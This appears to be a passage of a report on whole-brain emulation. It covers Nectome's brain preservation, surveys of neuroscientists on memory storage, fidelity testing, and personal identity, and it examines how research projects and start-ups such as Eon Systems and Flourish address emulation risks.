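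Since 2018, the company has faced the more practical problem of starting preservation soon enough after death. The law does not allow anyone to pump fixative into a living patient, so the team must wait until a terminally ill person has taken prescribed medication and a doctor has declared them dead. Delay makes the brain harder to preserve because blockages, swollen cells and contracting blood vessels stop the fixative from spreading evenly, according to *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026). Song originally hoped to have two hours to begin pumping, but experiments on rats reduced that to 12 minutes. Future Timeline (2026) puts the limit in the company's recent pig study at about 14 minutes, and Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports clear damage when pumping began after nearly 18 minutes.

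Song's team has completed the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes, and the preserved tissue appears traceable. But her best-preserved human brain came from a 46-year-old man whose body she reached about 90 minutes after death. Parts of it received no fixative, and Hayworth thought even the better parts were untraceable. Song writes that every other human brain she had preserved after an appreciable delay was also untraceable. The case for offering the service to people therefore rests on results from animals.

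She also arranged an outside check by Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body. He watched her preserve a rat after a five-minute delay, chose slices at random, had them imaged in Berkeley and consulted several neuroscientists. He concluded that the brain was traceable, even in the half that had spent a night in an oven at 60°C, and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome received. The test carries some weight because a bad result could have cost Nectome that money, but it covered one rat and the published account is Nectome's own.

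In 2026 Nectome began selling places for brain preservation. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026) circulated an article in which Nectome's Borys Wróbel said customers would need to donate their brain and body to research. In *Nectome*, Harms, an AI-alignment researcher, gives an early price of $20,000 after a theoretical 92% discount, which implies a full price of about $250,000. Harms bought two places but warned of "severe uncertainties", including whether the business will succeed. A preserved brain would need care until emulation was developed, so a bankruptcy could be as destructive as a bad scan.

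### What neuroscientists believe about stored memories

Nectome claims in its announcement, *Less Dead*, that according to current neuroscience, its method preserves enough detail to keep long-term memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, found much less agreement among neuroscientists than this claim implies. In late 2024 they surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference.

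| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do wiring and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details, mainly store long-term memories? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could scientists in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Would a brain successfully preserved by fixing and cooling keep enough information to decode some long-term memories? | Median probability 41% |
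| Could such a brain yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour, using recordings only from other members of the species? | Median probability 40% |
| Could an emulation do so if scientists also had detailed recordings from that individual's brain cells? | Median probability 62% |

The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% falls between two groups and doesn't mean that most neuroscientists think the chances are slightly worse than even. The memory specialists' median was 30%, compared with 50% for the rest, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance in such a small group. For a human customer, 40% is a more relevant figure than 62%, because nobody can record from all the cells of a living human brain.

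The best evidence for the optimists comes from surgery. Doctors sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their memories when they wake. Something stable must have held those memories without that activity. But it may not be the visible wiring alone, since some of the tiny spines on which synapses sit vanish in the cold and return to the same places when the brain warms.

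Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, and about a quarter of those who replied did not finish. The invitation mentioned only memory, so enthusiasts for uploading are less likely to have dominated the sample. Two of the three authors work for organisations linked to brain preservation. Participants were told to imagine a technically perfect procedure, so the figures for a real customer should be lower to allow for delay and mistakes.

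Respondents also estimated when an emulation would probably exist, with median dates of 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons gives a much earlier date for a human, the late 2040s, as an optimistic figure. If the respondents are right, somebody preserved today would have to stay in storage for a century.

Doctors are more sceptical. Zeleznikow-Johnston also led an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians, which epocrates summarises. Their median estimate of the chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for future revival was 25.5%, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Most physicians are not experts on memory, so the result is a better guide to how they might respond to a dying patient's request for preservation than to whether it works.

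### Why a copy is hard to test

Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria for judging a running emulation. The first shared benchmarks test how well a model predicts upcoming neural activity from earlier recordings and the wiring map. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests of behaviour in a body and of responses to controlled interference, such as silencing a group of neurons and checking that the model changes as the animal does. They treat whether a model counts as an emulation and how faithful it is as separate questions, since a program could run the right kind of processes and still be a poor copy.

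Tests of short-term predictions can miss the errors that would matter most to the person. In an invented example, faulty update rules make synapses 1% stronger each day than they should be, and nothing corrects the error. The synapses would be too strong by only about one part in a million after ten seconds, but about six times as strong as they should be after six months. A model with this fault could pass even an excellent ten-second test and still become a different person within a year.

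Longer tests are also difficult because even a perfect copy would soon stop matching the original spike for spike, since the two would have different experiences and neurons are noisy. Testers would have to determine whether the copy differs from the original more than the original would differ from itself on another day. Because the scan destroys the original, they could compare the copy only with existing information about the original. For a human, that would be a small sample of neural activity recorded before the scan, plus whatever friends, videos and medical records can supply.

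Conversation is a weak test, because a language model trained on the person's diary might convince grieving relatives. A better test would use memories that the person had never written down or told anyone. Before the scan, the person could seal a list of 100 such facts, each with three plausible false alternatives. An imitator would get about 25 right by guessing, so a score of 90 would be strong evidence that the copy had the person's memories. The test would not show whether the copy could form new memories or would still have the same temperament in a year.

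### From worms to people

Most researchers would therefore begin with animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and flies to learn which details an emulation can leave out. A mouse would come next, then perhaps a monkey, and finally a human.

| Stage | What success could show | What it could not show |
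|---|---|---|
| Worm, fish or fly | Which biological details matter; whether a model responds correctly when researchers interfere with it | Whether the method works in a mammal's much larger brain |
| Mouse | Whether a copy keeps something that one animal learned, and goes on learning normally | Whether language, personality or decades-old memories survive |
| Monkey | Whether the method works in a brain closer to ours, including for social behaviour | What the copy experiences, or whether it considers itself the same individual |
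| Human | Whether the copy has private memories and behaves like the original over months | Whether it is conscious, or is the same person |

A future volunteer would probably learn the most from the mouse stage. Researchers could teach one mouse a route through a maze, emulate its brain, and see whether the copy knew the way when copies of untrained mice did not. That would be much stronger evidence than the 2024 fly model offers, because flies share the instincts to feed and groom, whereas only the trained mouse would have learned the route. To test the update rules, researchers would then need to teach the copy a second maze and follow it for months.

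One success would not show that the procedure is safe. If 30 emulated mice in a row passed every test, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 successes without a failure, and at present prices nobody could afford that many mouse connectomes. The first human volunteer would also face risks that animal tests could not reveal, because a protein might matter only in human brains, for example. Observing a year of a human copy's life would take about ten weeks even at five times normal speed, which would delay any project that hopes to produce emulations quickly after AGI.

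### Whether the copy would be the same person

A copy that passed every test might still not be the person who agreed to the scan. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a person could survive uploading. He imagined doctors replacing 1% of a brain each month with digital parts that do the same job. The patient notices nothing and seems to survive each step, so they seem to survive the whole series, and it is hard to say why doing the same thing faster would kill them. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but much less sure about a method that destroys the brain and builds a copy afterwards.

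Another philosopher, Susan Schneider, thinks that such a copy would be somebody else. She argues that a person, like any other object, follows a continuous path through space, whereas uploading sends information to a computer without moving the brain. If the scan had spared the brain, the original person would still be there, and nobody would think they had moved into the computer. Destroying the brain does not change what happened in the computer, so the copy would be somebody else in that case too.

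Tests cannot settle whether the copy is the same person as the volunteer, because Chalmers and Schneider could agree about everything the copy says and does. The copy would remember volunteering and would probably insist that the procedure had worked. But the answer changes what the volunteer is agreeing to. If they would survive as the copy, they are accepting a dangerous operation, but if Schneider is right, they are agreeing to die so that a new person with their memories can exist. Some people might agree to that. Nectome's co-founder told MIT Technology Review that a simulation would be "close enough that it's worth something". An accurate consent form would have to describe both possibilities, and a company that promised customers they would wake up as software would be presenting a disputed view as fact.

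The issue already affects people considering preservation. Someone who is about to die gives up less than a healthy volunteer would. But the 12-minute limit means Nectome cannot wait for a natural death, so a customer may give up weeks or months of life for a copy that might not be them. They would also leave people who may not yet have been born to decide when to scan them and under what laws.

Two MIT doctoral students raise these dangers in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Catherine Liang says the risks are catastrophic if uploading merely copies consciousness while the original person dies. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain wiring in Boyden's laboratory, says there is no agreement on what makes a model good enough. He fears that people could hurt themselves by giving up their physical or mental health, or their agency, to build a digital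 model that "is not really 'them'".

People could be harmed by trusting a supposed copy of themselves long before anyone can emulate a human. A patient might stop treatment because they believed a backup was safe, or let a program trained on their messages make decisions for them after a stroke. Either mistake requires only a model convincing enough that nobody checks what it left out.

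## What publicly funded and academic neuroscience does about the risks

Most people who have written about the dangers of emulation do not work in the laboratories that might one day make it possible. Those laboratories depend largely on public grants and charities, and their scientists already answer to ethics committees for how they treat animals, patients and data. Four questions help to show whether any of that work touches the dangers of emulation:

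- What do the people running a project say it is for?
- Which of the five dangers do they mention in their own documents?
- Does anyone have the job of working on those dangers?
- Has anyone changed a decision because of them?

A changed decision is the best evidence that a project has responded to a risk, because a project can publish a great deal about ethics without changing any experiments. Scientists may also have considered a danger that the project's documents don't mention. They may have discussed it in meetings, and cancelled experiments often leave no public record.

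### The 2025 survey

The preface to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes it as a primarily technical document that does not examine ethical and social questions, consciousness or the preservation of personality. The introduction gives several reasons for pursuing emulation, including basic science, faster testing of psychiatric and neurological treatments, and AI with an architecture like the brain's, which might be easier to align with human values. The report therefore includes a safety argument for emulation but none against it.

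A narrow scope is reasonable for a technical survey, and this one states its scope openly. But it is also meant to attract new people to the field, and they will find little in it about what could go wrong. Some of the questions it omits arise from its own technical material. For example, its hardware estimates are for emulations that could not form new memories, but it does not discuss whether it would be ethical to run a person in that condition.

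The survey also recommends that specialised start-ups and focused research organisations (non-profits set up to complete one large project) take on more of the work. They may well be better than university laboratories at large engineering projects. But much ethical oversight is a condition of public grants, so the work could receive less oversight if it moves to these organisations.

### The Human Brain Project

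The European Union's Human Brain Project had a much larger ethics programme. The project ran from 2013 to 2023, with more than 100 partner organisations and a core budget of over €400 million, according to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*. At first it emphasised simulating the brain from the bottom up, which would have brought it close to emulation. After a public dispute, it reformed its leadership and concentrated on computing infrastructure for brain research. When its ethics staff describe this change, they mention a debate about the project's aims but no fear of what a simulated brain might do.

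*Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019) puts the ethics programme's share of the Human Brain Project's budget at about 3%, or some €12 million of the core funding. The programme's staff studied possible futures, consulted the public and advised researchers. Every subproject had an ethics rapporteur, an independent board advised the project, and the European Commission's outside reviewers checked it, sometimes two or three times a year.

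These people dealt mainly with research on humans and animals, personal data, intellectual property, misuse, and the effects of new technology on jobs. Stahl and colleagues considered the possibility that a brain simulation might become a person one of the more speculative issues. The project's philosophers did study consciousness, however. In 2019 Cyriel Pennartz, Michele Farisco and Kathinka Evers proposed signs of consciousness to look for in animals and machines, such as goal-directed behaviour and memory for past events. Scientists could look for these signs in an emulated mouse, but this test would have the same weakness as asking a human emulation whether it is conscious.

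The ethics staff also argued about how to prepare for problems that did not exist yet. Some wanted a "laundry list" of every issue the research might raise. The others objected that the list could be endless and leave too little time for each item. The staff eventually mapped the issues that people were already discussing, partly by how formally each was regulated.

In the Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), the project's ethics director, Bernd Stahl, looked back on the map. He found its categories still relevant after seven or eight years and now favours the list, because ethical problems usually change slowly. But he says the map left out the ethics of AI, which staff took up only towards the end of the project. This is a large omission for a project developing brain-inspired computers and robots. The subject was not wholly new to the project, since its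 Foresight Lab at King's College London had examined future computing and robotics by 2016.

The programme had its clearest effect on military and security uses. People usually call research "dual use" if it has both civilian and military applications. In *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*, Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues proposed looking at political, security, intelligence and military uses instead. They count research as a concern if such uses could threaten people's safety or well-being, or if the researchers don't consider those uses responsibly. Their definition includes brain-inspired computing, so it could plausibly cover an emulated soldier or spy.

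Research Professional News reported that the group published its opinion on 21 December 2018 and warned that open science makes it harder to manage how others apply brain research. The warning is another reason to be cautious about the open methods that Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended for emulation.

The opinion led the project to set up a working group to evaluate its own research for misuse, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*. The board also consulted citizens across Europe, as it describes in *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use of HBP research*. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that succeeded the project, has kept a planning tool, *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, that helps scientists look for worrying applications.

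The Human Brain Project had ethics staff and changed a procedure because of their work. There is no publicly known case of scientists delaying or redesigning a brain model because it might suffer, which would be a stronger result. In the Human Brain Project anthology, the policy scholar René von Schomberg credits the programme with contributing to responsible research but says its impact on innovation still needs attention. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a later vision for the field, recommends that future programmes anticipate problems, consult citizens, guard against misuse and consider human rights. These recommendations are sensible, but a laboratory could follow them all without deciding how to treat an emulated mouse.

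### The BRAIN Initiative, the Allen Institute and open brain models

The US government launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to develop tools for recording from and mapping brains. In 2023 it announced $150 million for work towards a wiring map of a whole mouse brain. The initiative has a neuroethics working group and funds ethics research through competitive grants. The leaders of the Human Brain Project's ethics work write that other large brain projects treat ethics as regulation rather than research, which is unfair given those grants.

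The NIH BRAIN Initiative's neuroethics working group published eight guiding principles in 2018, including protecting neural data, watching for malign uses and anticipating problems with autonomy. The principles suit brain implants and recordings better than software copies of brains. *The Limits of Dual Use*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, discusses the initiative alongside the Human Brain Project and argues that simply dividing research into civilian and military can hide harmful uses.

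The initiative's closest precedent for emulation concerns organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in dishes. The National Institutes of Health helped fund a 2021 National Academies report that considered whether organoids could become conscious. The committee thought this extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future but said the question might need revisiting as the tissue became more complex. The same kind of review would suit emulated animals, but no comparable official study of them appears to exist.

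The Allen Institute hopes that a digital brain would let scientists run countless virtual experiments, study Alzheimer's disease and addiction, and test drugs. Its May 2026 article on emulation has one sentence on ethics, which says that scientists must consider the ethics of emulating a brain and the role of AI. The article doesn't name a specific danger or anyone responsible for one. It also lists more accurate and efficient AI among the benefits, though people worried about spillover see better AI as the danger.

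Januszewski and Jain present the male fly map as an advance for neuroscience, and its public release let programmers connect it to video games within days. Brain mapping is also spreading beyond a few well-known projects. Davi Bock's laboratory at Janelia took the 21 million images behind an earlier fly connectome. He now wants to map smaller samples for researchers who lack the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). If he succeeds, many more laboratories will produce wiring maps, and asking a few large institutions about their ethics will cover less of the field.

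OpenWorm's volunteers want to build a complete digital worm and publish their code. In 2018 one contributor, Gopal Sarma, and two colleagues proposed that detailed simulations of simple animals, combined with research on human motivation, might help people build safer AI. Their proposal did not lead to an OpenWorm programme on the dangers of emulation.

The table sets these projects against the five dangers. A dash means that no public statement on the point is known.

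| Project | Spillover | Untrustworthy emulations | Copying and conflict | Suffering | Person scanned | Staff for these dangers | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | AI alignment given as a motive | Calls for tests of fidelity | Outside scope | Outside scope | Outside scope | – | – |
| Human Brain Project | Brain-inspired computing a goal; AI ethics taken up late | – | Military and security misuse | Work on consciousness; personhood "speculative" | Privacy and research on living people | Yes, for ethics generally | Set up a group on misuse |
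| BRAIN Initiative | – | – | Malign uses of neurotechnology | Organoids, not emulations | Safety and privacy of living people | Yes, for neuroethics generally | – |
| Allen Institute | Better AI given as a benefit | – | – | Ethics mentioned in general terms | – | – | – |
| Janelia and Google fly map | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenWorm | Contributor's proposal for safer AI | – | – | – | – | – | – |

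### Where existing rules stop

Scientists who map brains work under many rules, but nearly all of these protect living animals, living people or their data. The rules apply to gathering the material for an emulation, and most do not cover running it.

EU law on animal experiments covers live octopuses and their relatives, and live vertebrates, including larval fish that can feed themselves. The law therefore protects a laboratory mouse until a technician kills it to map its brain, but it would not protect an emulation of that mouse.

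The main US rules on research with people define a human subject as a living individual. Separate laws cover donations from the dead, but they were not written for donors whose brains might later run as software. Living human tissue has some extra safeguards. *Human brain slice cultures* recommends a formal misuse review for experiments that involve pathogens, viral vectors or extensive reprogramming of synapses. It does so because such work could help someone develop harmful drugs or nerve poisons, not because the tissue might provide a template for a digital worker.

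The EU's data protection law requires organisations to safeguard personal data, and the Human Brain Project used measures such as replacing names with codes. Such measures would do little to hide whose brain had been mapped if the map were detailed enough to run as a program, because the program could say who it was. The law also excludes the dead, although member states can add their own rules. Since the scan would destroy the brain, the person could lose the law's protection when the scan created the most intimate data about them.

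Restrictions on military research have a similar gap. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* explains that the EU programme that funded the Human Brain Project required research to focus exclusively on civil applications. This condition binds the researchers who accept the grant, but an army could still use their published results.

Ethics committees usually review research, but many uses of a copied mind would not be research. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes this gap for AI systems that model people's minds. A clinic might use one to predict a patient's responses as part of treatment, or an employer might use one to predict which workers will burn out, and these uses may not count as research. The paper proposes reviewing uses in proportion to their risk, which would also work for a company that sold emulation as a service.

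UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It deals mainly with technology that measures or alters people's nervous systems and the resulting data. It would be relevant to recordings taken from a volunteer before a scan, but applying it to the resulting emulation would require a generous reading. Chile has given brain activity constitutional protection since 2021, and Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. These measures also protect people from having their brains read or altered, but they do not protect emulations from their owners.

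No national law appears to regulate emulations by name. The EU's AI Act might apply to them because it defines an AI system broadly, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The Act protects people from AI but gives AI no rights. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, and a court might apply that law to emulations too.

Voluntary rules could come sooner. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) sets out principles on which institutions could base public commitments about the goals and limits of their research, self-regulation and public communication. A neuroscience laboratory could adopt such commitments before emulating a mouse and ask outsiders to check that it kept them.

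### Whether present models are too crude to be dangerous

Many neuroscientists would reply that their models are too crude to be dangerous. Mineault made this case for the virtual flies. The neuroethicist Judy Illes warns in the Human Brain Project anthology that unrealistic scenarios can distract people from crucial issues such as good brain health for everyone. Ethics staff have limited time, and leaked medical records already harm patients. But the neuroscientists' reply is much stronger for some of the five dangers than for others.

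This argument is convincing for the risk of untrustworthy emulations, because nobody relies on a virtual fly for advice or gives it any power. Scientists will need tests of fidelity before that changes, and they already have ordinary scientific reasons to develop them. The argument is also convincing for the risks of copying and conflict for now, because nobody needs to steal a fly model that anyone can download. But a laboratory that has always published everything may find it difficult to stop when its models become more valuable, so it would help to decide in advance what to withhold.

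The crudeness of current models doesn't fully answer the concern about suffering, because nobody knows how crude a model has to be to feel nothing. Simulations of mouse brains will also improve gradually, with no obvious point at which they stop being crude. Laboratories could decide now what would trigger an outside review, such as the first simulation of a mammal's brain that learns from simulated pain. The trigger would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would prevent people from postponing the question after every improvement.

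The crudeness of brain models is a weak argument against the risk of spillover into AI, because AI developers could use a partial emulation even if it were useless as a copy of an animal. A stronger argument is that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience in recent years. Institutions that advertise better AI as a benefit of brain models cannot fully rely on this argument, because they expect the borrowing to resume.

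Poor models increase the risk to the person scanned. People already pay for brain preservation in the hope of being emulated later, and the weaker the technology is, the less reason they have to expect success. In 2018, MIT ended its arrangement with Nectome after scientists raised this danger, a rare case of an academic institution changing course in response.

Waiting for better models would also leave little time to write rules. The Human Brain Project had ethics staff from the start but did not publish its opinion on misuse until December 2018, halfway through its ten years. If Schons is right that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s, people who want rules ready for it should start soon.

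### Using neuroscience to make AI safer

Some neuroscientists work on AI risk by trying to learn from the brain how to build safer systems. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assessed eight ways to do this. Its co-authors include Marblestone and Payne, who proposed mapping five mammal brains, and Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov, who later co-wrote the 2025 survey. The survey team therefore knew the safety literature when it chose to leave ethics out.

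The 2024 roadmap divides AI safety into three aims:

- Robustness, which means responding safely to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs.
- Specification, which means doing what people intended when their instructions were incomplete or ambiguous.
- Assurance, which means that people can check whether a system works as intended.

For robustness, researchers could train a model to predict how neurons in an animal's visual system respond to images. They would then work out what makes the animal's vision reliable and build that into AI. For assurance, they could examine the inner workings of an artificial network using methods adapted from the study of groups of neurons. Neither project would require emulating a whole brain.

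For specification, one idea is to infer what the brain treats as a reward. Certain neurons release dopamine when an outcome is better than the animal expected and fall quieter when it is worse. A standard model describes this signal as a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the future reward the animal expected in its earlier situation, V(s′) is the future reward it expects now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If scientists could measure the error δ and estimate the expectations, they could calculate the reward as r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s). For example, if the expectation was 4 and is now 3, the error is 2, and γ is 1, then the reward was 2 − 3 + 4 = 3.

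Biological rewards are complicated. Water is rewarding only to a thirsty animal, people's drives change during their lives, and different dopamine neurons carry different signals. Matching a learned standard can also be rewarding. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire more when its own attempt sounds better than expected. Human values may depend partly on similar processes, but Mineault and colleagues say that the circuits behind affection, parental care and social instincts remain poorly understood. They also warn that different reward functions may explain the same behaviour, so scientists could infer the wrong one.

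They are cautious about copying a whole person because humans fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and a straightforward copy would reproduce those faults. They also share the worry that a copy of an admired person, such as Gandhi, could go wrong. They therefore recommend copying particular useful features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This is safer than uploading a trusted person, but scientists must understand those features well enough to separate them from the rest.

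Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, but some of the projects they recommend don't fit that preference well. For example, they suggest simulating the entire mouse cortex with simplified neurons within seven years. Byrnes would rather leave the cortex until last, and opponents of emulation research would call such a model a partial emulation. The simulation might teach researchers a great deal about safe behaviour, but nobody has shown that it would help safety researchers more than AI developers.

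Neuroscience may also advance too slowly to inform AI safety. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while computing power for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, in five years scientists could record about twice as many neurons with electrodes and nine times as many with imaging, but AI computing power would grow by a factor of 64 to 1,000. These rates do not measure how well scientists understand the brain, but they suggest that safety lessons from neuroscience will arrive late unless researchers choose problems that need little new data.

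Later work has shifted back towards capability. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes giving AI models actions, a compositional structure and memory of particular events, partly to make them safer and easier to interpret. All three could also make the models more capable. The paper describes attention in transformers as emulating a brain process, but the 2026 memo on emulation found no neuroscience behind the transformer. Attention could resemble a brain process even if engineers didn't borrow the idea from neuroscience.

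The US National Science Foundation convened a workshop on neuroscience and AI in August 2025. The resulting roadmap, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), is organised around AI's weaknesses in dealing with the physical world, learning reliably, and using energy and data efficiently. It treats ethics as one of the conditions needed to support the work. A longer report, also titled *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), includes questions about how to design certifiably safe robots and whether research on human biases could improve alignment. Those are AI safety questions, but AI companies would also want to use solutions to all three weaknesses. If the roadmap succeeds, neuroscience could speed up AI development even if no one has emulated a brain.

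## What companies aiming at emulation or brain-derived AI do about the risks

A start-up mostly has to satisfy its investors, while a university laboratory has to satisfy ethics committees and funding agencies. A start-up's response to the dangers of emulation therefore depends more on its founders. The same four questions, about aims, dangers, staff and changed decisions, apply here.

Some private groups cite AI safety as a reason for their work, because they think digital people would help humanity cope with advanced AI. A company can sincerely hold this goal and still have no safety rules for its own technology, such as rules about what software and data it keeps back, whether outsiders can check its work, and what result would make it stop.

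### Why Eon Systems wants to upload people

Eon Systems, which made the embodied fly, has the most explicit safety motive. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), says emulation would help with treating brain diseases, discovering the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution invented, and uploading. He assumes that artificial superintelligence will arrive. At present, he writes, a few laboratories build opaque systems and everybody else hopes the systems are aligned. He thinks uploading is better because an uploaded person could run fast enough to keep up with AI and would retain their values, relationships and moral intuitions.

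This is the old hope that a copied human would start with human values, and the fly is no evidence for it. Andregg also promises that uploads will be editable, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that they will be aligned. Salamon warned that people who edited their own brains could quickly become inhuman. Someone else, such as an employer, might also change an upload's values.

The search for intelligence algorithms is a more serious problem for Eon's safety case. Any such algorithm would be at least as useful to the laboratories that worry Andregg, which have far more computers to run it on. He does not explain how Eon would keep it from them. Some people fear that emulation research will spill over into faster AI development, but Untapped Ventures, one of Eon's backers, counts that among the benefits of its investment because emulation could supply "biological blueprints for intelligence".

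Eon Systems' *Upload the Human* calls a digital human "aligned by definition", though the document appears to be a draft home page that the company may never have adopted. It also lists "AI licensing" beside the prices for uploading people. The phrase is ambiguous, but if Eon planned to license what it learned about brains to AI developers, it would be selling the by-product that is dangerous according to the spillover argument.

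### What Eon has promised about its fly

Eon has said more about suffering than any of the public projects that map fly brains. Andregg calls the fly a real uploaded animal, admits that nobody knows what it experiences, and says the company is working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". He adds that anyone who builds this technology has to care about the beings they create, starting at the smallest scale.

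Eon's promise resembles Sandberg's advice to give emulated animals the benefit of the doubt, but it is hard to see how a richer landscape would benefit the fly, since the model's vision barely affects its behaviour. A rule against needless punishment signals or a limit on how many copies run at once would be easier to check, but Eon has announced neither. The promise also covers only Eon's own fly, and anyone can download the brain model and treat it as they like.

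Eon's public claims are less careful than those of its engineers. Andregg says the fly has "91% behavior accuracy", but the 2024 paper gave that figure only for a set of narrow predictions. He does acknowledge that the fly cannot form long-term memories and that Eon had to guess the link to the muscles because nobody had scanned the body. Carboncopies judged that the demonstration fell short of a functional upload and said that proper validation would have to examine the model's internal circuits as well as its behaviour. Another critic responded with an essay titled *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

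Exaggeration matters more as the animals get larger. If a company describes a fly with fixed synapses as an uploaded animal, a dying customer may reasonably wonder what the company would accept as an uploaded person. Eon Systems has begun to address this. In March it said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, would ask for comments, and hoped to work on it with academic and industry groups. This is the closest thing to a safety practice the company has announced, since it bears on both untrustworthy copies and harm to the person scanned. A fidelity standard would still need a rule, such as a score below which Eon would not scan a human. In its two March posts, the company did not set limits on release, arrange outside review, or name a result that would make it stop.

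### Who could make Eon stop

Eon describes itself as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. If Eon is registered in Delaware, like most American start-ups with venture funding, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They must also report to shareholders at least every two years on their progress towards that benefit.

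These duties leave directors wide discretion. Delaware does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider verify it, although the company's charter can require both. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to strike the required balance, and they generally must together hold at least 2% of the shares. If a court accepted that an emulated person was a person, they might well count as someone the company affects, but they could not sue without shares. The law also sets no safety standard for the technology. Directors who sincerely believed that uploading would save humanity could cite the public benefit as a reason to go faster.

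Eon Systems lists Sandberg and Hanson as advisers, along with the neuroscientist Konrad Körding, who leads a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health to improve rigour in science. They know the dangers unusually well and could warn the company about suffering, falling wages or inflated claims. But Eon presents its advisers as people who will "propel" it towards its mission of emulating human-scale intelligence, not as overseers, and it has not said that they can delay or veto anything. The field also loses some independence, because two of the people best qualified to criticise Eon now advise it.

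No one at Eon Systems appears to have safety as their main job. *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, apparently a draft of the company's website, names 13 people, who work mostly on microscopy, data and neuroscience. None has a title that mentions safety or ethics. That is normal for such a small company, but the draft describes the work as an engineering sprint, so somebody would need the authority to interrupt it.

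Untapped Ventures names Aurelia Song as Eon's chief scientific officer and as the current leader of Nectome, which sells brain preservation. The draft home page proposes terminally ill patients and early adopters as the first humans to upload. If the two companies ever shared customers, Song would have an interest in saying that a preserved brain was good enough to scan and that the resulting emulation was good enough to count as the person. Customers would be safer if someone with no stake in either company made those judgements.

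### From a mouse to a human

Eon next hopes to emulate a mouse, within two years. Untapped Ventures described a map of the mouse brain's 75 million neurons as complete, which made this sound easier than it is. At the time, scientists had mapped only a cubic millimetre of cortex.

According to drafts of Eon's website, the company scans one cubic millimetre a month and is accelerating. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so one scan would take about 40 years at that speed, and finishing in two years would require scanning about 20 times faster. The draft home page also prices human uploads at $7 million each in the second year of its schedule, with four months of work per person. A human brain is about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one in four months would require 350,000 times the reported speed.

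| Year of the draft schedule | Price of a human upload | Expected market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7 million | Terminal patients and early adopters |
| 4 | $600,000 | Wider use, with drug-company partnerships and AI licensing |
| 6 | $100,000 | Mass access |

If Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is right, a company would have plenty of time to write safety rules. If the draft's dates are right, it would have almost none, and no time for the long series of animal trials that a human volunteer would want to see first. If Eon's leaders believe anything like the draft's schedule, they have more reason than Schons to decide now what would make them stop.

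### Flourish and the brain's core algorithm

Flourish has no plan to copy anyone's brain, and it has far more money than Eon, which raised a $3.5 million seed round. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported the financing in June, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of it. Flourish's founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier helped create Internet Explorer and sold a company that made nerve-reading wristbands to Meta. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Reardon also worked as a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors.

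Flourish aims to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build a much more efficient kind of AI, according to Chowdhry's *Flourish*. In a citybiz report reproduced in Simplify's *Flourish AI*, Jacob Vogelstein, one of the company's backers, similarly says it is looking for "the algorithms underlying intelligence". Vogelstein conceived and led MICrONS, the US intelligence research programme behind the cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex, and his business partner says the idea for Flourish came from that programme.

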